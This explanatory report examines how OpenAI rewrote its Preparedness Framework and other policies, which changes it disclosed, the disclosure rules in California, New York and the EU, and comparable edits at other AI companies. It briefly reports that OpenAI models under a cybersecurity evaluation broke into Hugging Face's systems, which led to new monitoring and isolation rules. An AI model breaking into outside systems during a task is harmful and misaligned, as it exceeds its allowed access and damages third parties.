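System cards report tests that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for, so a change to the framework can affect every later card. OpenAI published the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on 18 December 2023 and version 2 on 15 April 2025. It announced version 2 in a post that listed the main changes, and included a twelve-item change log in the document. OpenAI gave customers nothing comparable when it rewrote its usage policies in January 2024. But in version 2, OpenAI also dropped or weakened some commitments that neither the post nor the log mentions.

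| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 | Where OpenAI disclosed the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Rated on a four-level scale | Outside the framework | Post and log |
| A rival's high-risk release | No provision | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards, on conditions | Post and log |
| Safety drills | At least once a year | No schedule | Log only |
| Fine-tuned models | Tested for each kind of misuse | Fine-tuning required in fewer cases | Nowhere |
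| Timing of tests | Includes every more-than-twofold rise in effective compute | Before release, and at chosen points in development | Nowhere |
| Outside checks | Independent auditors "will" check evaluations | If OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and it is feasible | Nowhere |
| Internal reports | Monthly, to leadership and the board | No schedule | Nowhere |
| "Critical" hacking ability | Exploits for "all software projects" | Exploits for "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Nowhere |

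### The changes OpenAI announced

Under its 2023 safety framework, OpenAI tracked how persuasive its models were. The top level, "critical," meant that a model could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. In 2025 OpenAI limited the framework to risks of severe harm, which it defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It decided that persuasion didn't meet its criteria and planned to deal with it through its guide to model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

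In *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called downgrading persuasion risk a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. An unnamed safety researcher from outside OpenAI found it reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to test before release. They could respond the same week because OpenAI had announced the change.

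The provision about rivals lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another company releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn that the provision was a sign of a coming race to the bottom. The full text partly addresses this concern by requiring OpenAI to rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and publicly acknowledge the change. OpenAI would judge most of this itself, but outsiders can check for the acknowledgement, and lowering safeguards under this provision without one would break OpenAI's own rule.

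Goldman and Kahn also reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models, having previously refused to release anything above "medium." The change is smaller than it sounds because the 2023 limit applied to the risk left after safeguards. OpenAI could already release a model with high underlying risk if safeguards reduced that risk to medium.

The bigger change is in how OpenAI decides whether safeguards are good enough. In 2023 it planned to rerun the same tests on the safeguarded model. In the 2025 log, OpenAI called this approach "flawed" and replaced it with an assessment of each safeguard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, in the newsletter ailabwatch, describes the new version as clearer and better structured, but objects that it "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't specify how confident OpenAI has to be in the safeguards.

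### What Adler noticed

Steven Adler's complaint was about fine-tuned models. In 2023 OpenAI promised to run its tests "also on fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector." This meant training a copy of the model to be as good as possible at, say, planning a cyberattack, and then measuring how good it was.

In the 2025 version, OpenAI says its tests should approximate what an attacker could get out of the model and be tailored to the access that attacker is expected to have, "e.g. doing finetuning if the weights will be released." Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can train the model further.

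The post and the log contain no mention of the narrower wording. In the closest log entry, OpenAI says it now gives "more detail" on how it draws out a model's abilities and will consider a range of techniques. Someone who read only that entry would probably think the testing had become more thorough.

Adler was therefore right that OpenAI had dropped a general promise and hadn't pointed this out. But Goldman and Kahn's summary that the framework "no longer requires" tests of fine-tuned models is a little too broad. Under the 2025 text, letting customers fine-tune an existing model can count as a new deployment that needs testing. OpenAI also still tests versions of its models that almost never refuse a dangerous request, and may make a separate variant for this purpose. However, according to a footnote, models that OpenAI itself fine-tunes from one below the "High" threshold will "ordinarily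 not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to think their abilities have grown significantly.

The narrower rule is reasonable in that testing a fine-tuned copy overstates what users could do with a model if nobody outside the company can fine-tune it. But someone could steal the weights, and fine-tuning can bring out abilities that clever prompts miss. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a "lower bound" on what a model can do.

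OpenAI has kept testing fine-tuned versions of models whose weights it plans to release, the case named in the new wording. Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in 2025, it maliciously fine-tuned the model to see whether the model could reach the High threshold for biological and chemical or cybersecurity risks. METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, though OpenAI had limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. This doesn't show how often OpenAI fine-tunes models whose weights it keeps private, which the 2023 promise also covered.

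OpenAI does not appear to have publicly answered Adler on this point. In Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), OpenAI safety researcher Sandhini Agarwal defended the revision in general terms, saying that the framework was meant to focus on catastrophic risks and was "not the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI." That explains why OpenAI dropped persuasion, but not why it dropped fine-tuning, since a fine-tuned model could help someone cause a catastrophe. Adler was less hostile than the word "quietly" suggests. He wrote on X that he was "overall happy" with the update, which he said had probably taken a lot of work and "wasn't strictly required."

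### Other changes missing from the log

OpenAI introduced the log as a list of "key changes," so the company never claimed it was complete. Still, some omissions matter about as much as the one Adler found.

The 2023 framework required new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Effective compute is a measure of training that accounts for better methods as well as more computing power. OpenAI may have thought this rule was outdated, since it wrote in 2025 that advances in reasoning could produce new abilities with less training than before. But it could have given that reason in the log. Without the rule, OpenAI has more discretion over when to test a model that is still in training.

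OpenAI committed to independent audits with the words "will be audited," although its own Safety Advisory Group could decide how often they took place, which weakened the commitment. The offer to work with outside testers "when available and feasible" leaves the company much more room to do without them.

The last row of the table shows a change that made the policy stricter for OpenAI, by making the "critical" threshold easier to reach. A model that could find serious flaws in many critical systems, but not in all software, meets the 2025 definition but would have fallen short of the first half of the 2023 one. OpenAI left this change out of the log too, so not all the omitted changes weakened a rule. Some omissions may only reflect how hard it is to summarise a complete rewrite.

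As with GPT-4.5, it can matter whether a model counts as "frontier." The 2025 framework covers "every frontier model" that OpenAI plans to release. The week the framework came out, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model, according to Goldman and Kahn. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told them that companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish evaluations of powerful models.

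### The governing documents

OpenAI has changed some of its commitments without editing any web page. Its tax returns used to state that the public could see its governing documents, conflict-of-interest policy and financial statements on request. WIRED reported in January 2024 that it had asked for these documents and received only a financial statement, which left out most of the company's operations. OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix said that since 2022 the company had followed industry standards by not distributing other internal documents.

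US nonprofits have to tell the tax authorities whether they make such documents public, but federal tax law doesn't require them to release most of these documents, so OpenAI was probably free to withdraw the offer. But it doesn't seem to have announced the change, and it gave its reason only after a reporter asked. If the new practice began in 2022, it went largely unnoticed for more than a year.

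Outsiders could discover OpenAI's refusal to provide its governing documents only by asking for them, because comparing versions of a web page would not have revealed it. The refusal mattered more because OpenAI's board had fired and reinstated Sam Altman in November 2023, and the documents would have helped outsiders understand the directors' powers.

### Brundage and the history of GPT-2

Miles Brundage complained that OpenAI was "rewriting history" about why it at first withheld the full GPT-2 model in 2019. In its 2025 post on safety, OpenAI linked this caution to a belief that AGI would arrive in one sudden leap. The company argued that people who expect a leap treat present systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power," and said it had taken this approach with GPT-2.

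Brundage, who took part in the discussions about the release, wrote on X that "none of it" was based on expecting a sudden leap. Brundage called the release incremental, with lessons shared at each step, and "100% consistent" with OpenAI's current practice of releasing systems gradually and learning from their use, Nolan reported.

The February 2019 announcement mostly supports Brundage on the motive. OpenAI said it was worried about malicious uses, such as misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated spam and phishing. These were risks from GPT-2 itself or from models much like it, and the announcement doesn't mention a sudden arrival of AGI.

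The first announcement gives less support to his account of the plan. OpenAI released a small version of the model straight away and called its decision an experiment, but promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. The release was gradual, but the announcement hadn't set out those steps.

OpenAI's newer account also has some basis. In its 2019 announcement, the company quoted its Charter's prediction that safety concerns would reduce publication, and said that such concerns might grow. It evidently saw GPT-2 partly as practice for later models, but its newer claim about why it was practising is unsupported. Some staff may have privately expected a sudden leap, but Brundage, who was there, denies that this expectation shaped the decision. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

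Brundage's larger concern was that the new account of GPT-2 would make caution look alarmist, and that people would need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before they could act on a worry. Altman's 2026 principles also treat the early worry about GPT-2 as misplaced, which suggests that the new account has lasted.

### What California's law requires

OpenAI made all these changes when no law specifically required it to explain them. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

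These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and review it at least once a year. If a developer makes a "material modification," it has 30 days to publish the modified framework and a justification for the change. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

The 30 days run from the change, so a new rule can be in force for almost a month before the public sees it. In OpenAI's recent practice with its usage policies, by contrast, customers had a month to read the new rules before they applied. The law also doesn't expressly require a company to mark what it changed or keep the old version online, so anyone who wants to check the justification against the texts may still need an archived copy of the old version.

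The law doesn't define "material." In other areas of US law, a fact is generally material if a reasonable person would consider it important when making a decision. By that standard, dropping persuasion from the Preparedness Framework would clearly have been material, unlike correcting a typo. Changing "will be audited" to "when available and feasible" would very likely have been material too, because it affects how far outsiders can trust the results.

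Fine-tuning is a harder case. A company could argue that it had only matched its tests to realistic threats, but a rule that removes a whole class of tests seems important enough to need a justification. The company could also treat a rewrite as a single modification and justify it in general terms, as OpenAI did in April 2025, but it is unclear whether that would satisfy the law.

### New York and the European Union

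New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish materially changed frameworks. Its main additions are to enforcement. It creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours (California normally allows 15 days), and sets penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

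The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Companies that sign it agree to keep a changelog for any update to their safety framework, with a version number, a date, and an explanation of how and why the text changed. The duty covers minor changes as well as material ones, so a company can't avoid it by deciding that an edit is minor.

But the changelog is mainly for regulators. A company sends the full framework and its updates to the EU's AI Office, and publishes a summary only as far as needed to assess or reduce the risks. The company would probably have to explain an edit like the one Adler found to the AI Office, but the public might never see the explanation.

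### Which document the law covers

OpenAI responded to these rules in May 2026 with a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which it designated as its framework under California's law and as the public summary under the EU code. OpenAI promises to record material updates and their justifications in a changelog and publish them within 30 days, but the framework doesn't define "material" either. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates, and material ones go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary.

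OpenAI still calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, but doesn't name it as the document that California's law covers. So if OpenAI removed another kind of test from the Preparedness Framework, it could argue that it had not modified its legal framework and did not have to justify the change. A regulator might answer that the law defines a framework by its content, not its title, and that OpenAI itself says the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices."

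The legal framework is broader than the Preparedness Framework in some ways. It covers incidents that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, a much lower threshold. It also includes "harmful manipulation," which covers influence operations and election interference, so part of what OpenAI had removed in 2025 came back a year later in a document written to meet legal requirements. But OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory," sets no risk levels for manipulation, and still prefers monitoring after release to testing before it.

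Trackers may miss changes to this framework because its text is in a PDF, and the web page only introduces it. In September 2026, related links and loading text on the page set off an alarm. ConductAtlas (2026) then stated that the document itself was unchanged in substance, but its diff covered only the web page and couldn't show that.

### The rewrite announced in August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that its then-unreleased model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, cites both events as reasons for an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework." In it, OpenAI also promises to "evolve"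 that framework.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite already in progress and said most of the framework dated from 2023. That is true of its basic structure, but OpenAI had replaced most of the wording in 2025.

OpenAI was open about the new safeguards themselves. It said it had paused one kind of training for two weeks, required stronger isolation for code written by its models, and extended automated monitoring to all training and evaluations that used tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. It estimated that the monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. These changes all made the rules stricter, so the company had little reason to hide them.

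In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level, but it did not do so. Its rule for Critical cybersecurity capabilities was to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had met that threshold, and linked to the April 2025 announcement as the framework in force.

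The expected update had therefore not arrived, though OpenAI hadn't strictly broken a promise, because it had written "expect." On the rule about halting, the company could say that it had paused many Astra workloads and specified the necessary safeguards in its August and September posts. A critic could reply that a standard for the most dangerous models belongs in the framework, where a diff would show any later change. The wording of the threshold may also have mattered, because OpenAI based its decision on Astra's ability to attack "many well-protected systems," which matches the 2025 definition better than the 2023 one.

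On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* gave early guidelines for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about a system's risks. The company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices." On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards from training to release. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI now monitored all internal uses of its models that involved tools, and said the July incident had shown that isolated computing environments weren't enough on their own.

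OpenAI published each of these changes with reasons, but it does not appear to have issued a third version of the Preparedness Framework by early December. Anyone who wants to know its current rules has to piece them together from the 2025 framework, the legal framework and at least four posts. In August, for example, OpenAI set a 30-minute target for alerting staff to suspicious behaviour by a model. If a later post left that target out, readers couldn't tell whether OpenAI had dropped it, and comparing old and new copies of the August post wouldn't help.

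## Whether the edits form a pattern

Critics often treat OpenAI's silent edits as part of a steady retreat from its promises. The OpenAI Files, which the Tech Oversight Project and the Midas Project compiled from more than 200 sources, alleged that the company had repeatedly failed to keep its safety commitments. But most of that evidence concerns matters other than edited pages, such as restrictive non-disclosure agreements and directors' conflicts of interest.

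The table lists twelve edits to OpenAI's documents, including three that the company labelled openly. It leaves out new documents, such as the 2026 principles, and small edits that only trackers recorded.

| Edit | Logged and described? | Effect on commitments | Time until noticed | Who noticed | What OpenAI said |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core values replaced, autumn 2023 | Neither | Unclear | At most 17 days | Business Insider, Semafor | No known explanation |
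| Military ban removed, January 2024 | Logged, not described | Loosened | 2 days | The Intercept | Simpler rules; later, national security work |
| "Politically unbiased" line cut, January 2025 | Neither | None (a recommendation to the industry) | About a day | TechCrunch | "Streamlining" |
| Diversity page redirected, early 2025 | Neither | Loosened | Probably at most 24 days | TechCrunch | No known explanation |
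| "Not a frontier model" cut, February 2025 | Neither | Slightly tightened | Around the launch | Interconnects | No known explanation |
| Preparedness Framework rewritten, April 2025 | Logged, partly described | Mostly loosened | About a day | Steven Adler | Defended the rewrite in general terms |
| Rule on professional advice reworded, October 2025 | Logged, not described | Little change | About a month | Several outlets | The rule wasn't new |
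| "Safely" dropped from tax return, November 2025 | Dated, not described | Loosened | About 3 months | Ebrahim, Willison | No explanation of this change |
| Department of War post, March 2026 | Labelled and described | Tightened | At once | OpenAI announced it | Quoted the new contract terms |
| GPT-5.5 system card, April 2026 | Labelled, mostly described | None | At once | OpenAI announced it | Added information on safeguards |
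| Astra scores changed, September 2026 | Neither | None (test results) | About a day | Fortune | Noise and "fixes" |
| Usage policies, October 2026 | Logged, mostly described | Mostly tightened | At once | OpenAI announced it | Clarifications and a new approval rule |

OpenAI gave no notice of five of these twelve edits. It dated or logged four others but left out at least part of what mattered. For the remaining three, it described most or all of what changed. Four edits loosened a commitment, three tightened one, and five did neither or are unclear.

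All four loosenings are among the nine edits that OpenAI didn't properly disclose. With only twelve edits in total, this could be chance. If the four loosenings were scattered at random among the twelve, they would all be among those nine about a quarter of the time (in 126 of 495 possible arrangements).

Reclassifying a row or two would also change the result. For example, the Preparedness Framework is a single row, even though OpenAI announced only some of the loosenings in it.

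People noticed five of the nine edits within about two days. That is probably quicker than usual, because the table can only include edits that someone noticed.

### Three explanations

Perhaps OpenAI weakens its commitments where few people will look. If so, we would expect it to log changes that strengthen its commitments more reliably than changes that weaken them, and to give its real reasons only when asked.

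The removal of the military ban is the best evidence of concealment. OpenAI left it out of the changelog and doesn't seem to have mentioned its defence work until reporters asked. In October 2026, the changelog again omitted a change that loosened the rules, which gave OpenAI the power to exempt partners from some of them.

But OpenAI has also failed to log changes that would have made it look better, such as the approval requirement for national security uses and the stricter definition of "critical" hacking ability. If it were trying to hide its retreats, it would have started with the two loosenings of the Preparedness Framework that critics attacked most, on persuasion and on rivals' releases, but it announced both openly.

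Alternatively, OpenAI may simply have grown faster than its publishing procedures. If so, we would expect it to leave out good and bad news about equally, make plain mistakes, and improve over time. The Astra post fits this well, since OpenAI changed several scores and then changed some of them back. The recent improvements in how OpenAI publishes its usage policies also fit.

It is also normal for AI companies to rewrite their privacy policies often. In *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025) extracted 3,463 sentence-level edits from the companies' privacy documents. They found that most edits added text and that the main causes were new products and pressure from regulators. They counted 22 versions of OpenAI's privacy policy between February 2021 and June 2025, roughly one every two and a half months. Anthropic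 and xAI rewrote theirs about as often.

Poor discipline doesn't explain the removal of the military ban very well, however, since OpenAI properly explained its new terms of use in the same month. Carelessness might explain why the log entry was vague, but not why OpenAI deleted the ban.

The remaining possibility is that the edits look bad because reporters and campaigners publish only the bad ones. If so, the unreported edits should be mostly harmless, and the available records suggest that they are. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of AI companies' safety frameworks, found nine files that companies had replaced without changing the version label. Only Meta's replacement changed a commitment. OpenAI's June 2025 replacement mostly fixed punctuation.

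Outsiders can also make a harmless edit sound sinister. In September 2026, the related links on the GPT-5.5 system card's page changed and no longer included a post about the Hugging Face break-in. ConductAtlas rated the change low in severity, but described OpenAI in its summary as "removing references to specific prior security incidents."

Reporters do sometimes cover the times OpenAI tightens its policies. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) appeared a day after OpenAI published its new rule for services that resell access to its models. But OpenAI had announced that change, so nobody had to discover it. Selective reporting also can't account for the individual cases, because OpenAI did remove the military ban.

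### The selection problem

Suppose a company makes 200 edits, of which 10 loosen a rule. Outsiders report 8 of those 10 but only 2 of the other 190. Readers then see ten edits, 80% of which loosen a rule, although only 5% of all the edits did.

The reported share is also a poor guide to how badly a company behaves. If the company had loosened a rule in 50 of its 200 edits and outsiders had reported edits at the same rates, readers would see 40 loosenings and one or two other edits. The reported share would rise only from 80% to about 96%, even though the true share had grown fivefold. The number of reported loosenings would be a better guide, since it would rise from 8 to 40, but only if outsiders had watched equally closely in both cases.

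Selective reporting can even create a false link between silence and loosening. Suppose a company loosens its policies 10 times and tightens them 10 times, and announces half of each kind of change. Reporters find four of the five silent loosenings but ignore the silent tightenings because they seem less newsworthy. The public record then contains four silent loosenings and no silent tightenings, so the company appears to have hidden only loosenings.

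This could easily have happened with OpenAI. Of the nine edits it didn't properly disclose, only the one to the GPT-4.5 system card tightened anything, and people noticed that edit because it looked odd.

### A study that could settle the question

To test whether the edits form a pattern, researchers would need every version of the documents from OpenAI and several other companies, collected by a complete tracker. They would split each revision into individual changes and remove names and dates. Readers who didn't know which company had written a passage, or which version came first, would judge which wording was stricter. Other readers would then check whether the company's changelog or announcement disclosed the change.

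If OpenAI is concealing edits that loosen its policies, it should disclose them less often than edits that tighten them, and the gap should be wider than at other companies. If it is only disorganised, it should fail to disclose both kinds about equally often. If the apparent pattern comes from selective reporting, the edits covered in the press should look much worse than the full set of edits.

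The sample would have to be fairly large. If a company failed to disclose 70% of the changes that loosened its policies and 50% of those that tightened them, researchers would need about 93 changes of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. OpenAI's usage policies alone probably haven't had that many changes, so the study would have to cover other documents too.

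Open Terms Archive's two generative AI collections already contain much of the raw material. ConductAtlas' *AI governance observatory* also lists 9,467 provisions across 59 AI platforms.

No published study seems to meet all these conditions, but Zhu's comes close. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of safety frameworks at seven companies. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for instance, the scope of a rule, the threshold that triggers it, or how firmly it binds the company. Zhu then checked whether the company's own account of the revision disclosed the change clearly, mentioned the subject without saying what had changed or in which direction, or left the change out.

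Eight of the revisions came with an account of the changes. In these, companies failed to clearly disclose 64% of material changes and left out 30% altogether. The table gives the results for four companies. Its last column covers only commitments that already existed.

| Revision | Material changes | Not clearly disclosed | Left out altogether | Share of changed commitments weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
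| OpenAI, beta to version 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |

OpenAI weakened, removed or moved out of the framework almost every existing commitment that it materially changed. If new commitments are included, weakenings make up 71% of its changes. But OpenAI disclosed its changes about as well as any other company. It left 57% of them undisclosed, the lowest overall rate among the six companies that published an account of their changes, though the margin of error (42% to 71%) is too wide for a firm ranking.

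One of the weakened commitments that OpenAI did not mention concerned outside scrutiny. In 2023 the company promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" when it released models. In 2025 it kept only a clause that left outside evaluation to its own discretion.

Across all the companies, Zhu found that 70% of weakenings weren't clearly disclosed, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Most of that gap comes from changes that companies mentioned but didn't describe clearly, since they left out similar shares of weakenings (33%) and strengthenings (30%) altogether. So companies mention the subjects of weakened rules about as often as those of strengthened ones, but they are less likely to admit that a rule has become weaker. Google DeepMind, for example, removed the example of a doubling in the speed of AI progress from one of its danger thresholds, and described its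 thresholds as "sharpened." OpenAI's habit of writing "clarified" in its changelog is similar.

Zhu considers two theories about organisations that might explain this. Under "structural secrecy", which the sociologist Diane Vaughan used to explain how NASA came to launch the space shuttle Challenger, no part of a large organisation sees everything the others are doing. A changelog will therefore have gaps, but the gaps shouldn't favour good news. "Decoupling" means that an organisation presents itself to outsiders differently from how it acts, so its changelog would favour good news. Zhu thinks the results fit decoupling better but doesn't infer intent, which seems right, since the people who write changelogs may just be keener on the safeguards they have added.

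The study has serious weaknesses. Claude models did much of the coding, and Anthropic, which makes them, is one of the companies studied. Some of the models worked without seeing earlier judgments, but the companies' identities weren't hidden. Zhu was the only human coder, and two further Claude models often disagreed with Zhu about whether a change was fully or only partly disclosed. The study also covers only one OpenAI revision and none of OpenAI's usage policies, so it can't show whether the January 2024 changelog entry was typical.

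Even a perfect study of this kind would measure only what companies publish. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a company might strengthen its internal processes while simplifying its public documents, or do the reverse.

### Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI

Google made an edit very similar to OpenAI's removal of its military ban. In February 2025 it removed from its AI principles a pledge not to pursue AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It announced the revised principles in a blog post that didn't mention the deleted pledge. Bloomberg and other outlets reported the deletion the same day.

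In early 2025, Anthropic removed its White House commitments from its website without notice, and the Midas Project found the deletion.

Anthropic has been much more open about its Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to the Preparedness Framework. It has published redlines, which are copies with every change marked, for five revisions. OpenAI has published nothing like this for its framework. But Anthropic didn't publish a redline for its largest revision, version 3.0 of February 2026, which dropped its core commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety standards.

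Anthropic did explain that decision at length. According to Gallagher, Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." Yet Zhu found 27 material changes in version 3.0 that Anthropic left out of its account. In one, the company dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

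Anthropic had already softened the pause commitment in October 2024, and Zhu found no mention of the change in the company's account. The original policy committed the company to pausing scaling or delaying deployment if its safety procedures fell behind. Under version 2.0, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk" if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place immediately.

xAI is the least open of these companies. It published no account of any of its four revisions, in which Zhu counted 88 material changes.

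Other AI companies have loosened their rules too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that reviewers for an AI safety index had found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakening or dropping earlier commitments to pause development. Competition is a likely cause, since a company that pauses alone falls behind the others, but it doesn't explain why companies describe the changes so vaguely.

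A single company may disclose some changes and not others, as Meta has. In March 2025, it replaced its safety framework under the same version label and narrowed the set of models covered, without saying so. When it weakened its response to a high-risk model in the 2026 version, from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations," it stated the change plainly in the changelog.

In October 2026, a dispute arose over new commercial terms Meta had published for business accounts. The terms, due to take effect on 30 October, allowed Meta to crawl websites associated with those businesses and train its products on the content. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Removes Commercial Terms Language Experts Said Allowed Scraping of News Sites* (2026) reports that Nieman Lab, a journalism publication at Harvard, asked three legal experts to review the terms. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, said the terms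 clearly gave Meta permission to train AI on news publishers' sites.

Meta removed the sentence about using the content on 17 October, two days after Nieman Lab's report. Meta said that the terms had only applied to its advertising and business products and that its use of web crawlers hadn't changed. Bot Mutiny couldn't tell from the reports it reviewed whether the separate permission to crawl the sites is still there. Unlike OpenAI when it dropped its military ban, Meta had published the terms before they took effect, so critics could object in time.
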